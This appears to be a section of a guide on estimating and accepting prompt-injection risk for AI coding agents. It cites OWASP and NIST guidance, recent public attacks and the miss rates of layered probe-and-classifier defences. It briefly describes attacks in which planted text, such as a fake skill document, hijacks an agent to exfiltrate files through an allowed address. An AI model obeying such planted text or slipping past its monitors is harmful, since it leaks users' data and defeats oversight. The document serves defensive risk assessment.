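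Incident reports show that an attack has worked outside a laboratory, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often it works. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranked prompt injection first in its 2026 list for applications built on language models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to stop these attacks, so fewer successful ones reach public databases. That may be true, but the count would also be low if attacks were rare or victims failed to notice them. The ranking reflects what practitioners worry about, and a team can't convert it into a success rate.

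### When to reopen the judgement

Four notable attacks on coding agents became public within about a hundred days in 2026. On 11 June, *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) covered Tenet Security's work. On 1 July, *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (eWeek, 2026) covered 0DIN's demonstration, and on 22 July Underhill described the Azure DevOps attack. Plugin4Shell followed in September, and *Same Flaw Found in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot* (The Information) presented it as an immediate risk to businesses. A team that reviewed its judgement of the remaining risk once a year could have missed all four for months. Teams should therefore review that judgement after events such as these, as well as on a regular schedule.

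Every rate in the worked estimate describes Fable 5.1, which Anthropic replaced with Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The team should mark these rates as out of date until it has new ones, even though the new model may well be more resistant to injections. Fable 5.2 is also faster and cheaper, so developers may run more sessions with it and encounter more planted text.

**A new tool** that returns text adds a route for injections, and many tools also add actions the agent can take. VentureBeat reports that within days of the launch of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the security company PromptArmor found a way to steal users' files. The planted text was in a document that looked like a skill, and the files were sent out through an Anthropic address that the sandbox allowed. A team that adopted the product at launch would have needed to reassess the remaining risk almost at once.

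**A new permission** can increase the harm from an attack even if the success rate stays the same. If the invented team gave its agent a production credential and the share of successful attacks that cause harm rose from 10% to 50%, every figure for harmful successes would be five times as high.

When someone publishes an attack route that is already in the inventory, the team can test the published attack against its own agent. If the route isn't in the inventory, the team should add it and search old session logs for signs that someone has used it. The team should also reconsider its assumptions about unlisted routes, because each omission suggests that the inventory was less complete than the team believed.

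A trigger is most useful when two people would agree on whether it has occurred. Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work is a good example. According to VentureBeat, it lists conditions under which its conclusions would no longer hold, such as fewer than 25 technical staff having meaningful insight into a model's behaviour. A team could set similar thresholds for prompt injections, such as reopening the judgement after any week in which it confirms ten or more planted texts. If the true average is four a week and the encounters are independent, chance alone would produce such a week less than 1% of the time.

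The team can often keep using the agent with the new tool or permission turned off until the review is complete.

### Guidance from OWASP and NIST

OWASP advises developers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's defences, and to limit what the model can do and what its output can reach. Its 2026 list also moved "excessive agency" from sixth place to third. Excessive agency means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its task needs, and OWASP recommends reducing all three. In the worked estimate, following this advice would mainly lower the share of successful attacks that cause harm.

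OWASP (2026) connects the entries in the list to other security frameworks, including those of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In December 2025, OWASP (2025) introduced a separate list for agents. Its first entry is "Agent Goal Hijack", with the example of hidden prompts that made AI assistants silently leak data. A team can use both lists to check its record for obvious gaps, but a ranking of risks isn't enough to decide how much risk to accept.

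NIST's work on agents builds on SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST has published a concept paper and action plan for AI "control overlays", which adapt the catalogue to particular kinds of system. DHInsights lists five proposed uses, and coding assistants fall under the one for single-agent systems. The catalogue already includes controls for least privilege, inventories and continuous monitoring, so a team can start using them before the overlay is finished.

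In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also asked the public for information on securing AI agents. VentureBeat reports that the center warned of hijacking and backdoor attacks in its request, and that corporate buyers were starting to ask vendors for numerical evidence about agent security.

### How much risk is acceptable

OpenAI says prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, but argues for using agents anyway. It compares injection to scams and social engineering, which people also haven't eliminated, and aims to make attacks harder and more expensive. It advises users to limit which accounts agents can access and to give them narrow instructions. The NCSC also doubts the problem will ever be fully fixed, but advises against using language models where the remaining risk is intolerable.

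Anthropic points to falling attack success rates, such as Fable 5.1's improvement over Fable 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, and to layered defences. In Claude Code's automatic mode, an attack has to get past both the injection probes and the classifier.

How much the second layer helps depends on whether the same attacks tend to get past both. In separate tests, the probes missed about 20% of the stronger attacker's successes against Opus 5, and the classifier allowed 11% of dangerous commands. If these rates applied to the same attacks and the failures were independent, about 2.2% of the attacks that succeeded against the model would get through. If every attack that got past the classifier also got past the probes, the figure would be 11%. Testing the layers together would show the actual figure for a given attacker. Anthropic did this for browser agents, and one of 1,100 attempts against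 Fable 5 succeeded, after a handover to Opus 4.8.

Willison, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, is suspicious of products that claim to stop 95% of attacks, because in web security "95% is very much a failing grade". In the worked estimate, a defence that stopped 95% of attacks would still allow about ten successes a year, and an attacker who could keep trying would eventually succeed. Narisetty and colleagues make a similar point about defences that fail more often as attempts accumulate. Such defences reduce the number of incidents but do not limit how many can occur.

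The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* argues that comparing prompt injection to scams shifts responsibility away from OpenAI, because people can learn to recognise scams but users can't repair a flaw in the model. It also argues that agents are hard to justify for banking or confidential documents while the flaw remains. The criticism of the comparison is fair, although people are not a reliable safeguard either. In the test that Hyrax reports, they stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands.

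Willison, OpenAI and Anthropic largely agree that attacks will sometimes succeed. They differ more over what an agent should be able to do when that happens. Willison favours designs that prevent untrusted text from triggering any consequential action, which would make the attack success rate much less important. OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict their agents, but the agents they sell can read strangers' text and take consequential actions in the same session, so both companies depend more on keeping that rate low.

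A team can set a different acceptable risk for each action. It might accept four successful attacks a year if the worst result is a wasted afternoon in a disposable copy of the repository. For an agent that can deploy code to a payment system, even one harmful success in 69 years might be too many, especially since that estimate is based on an attacker who only copies known attacks.
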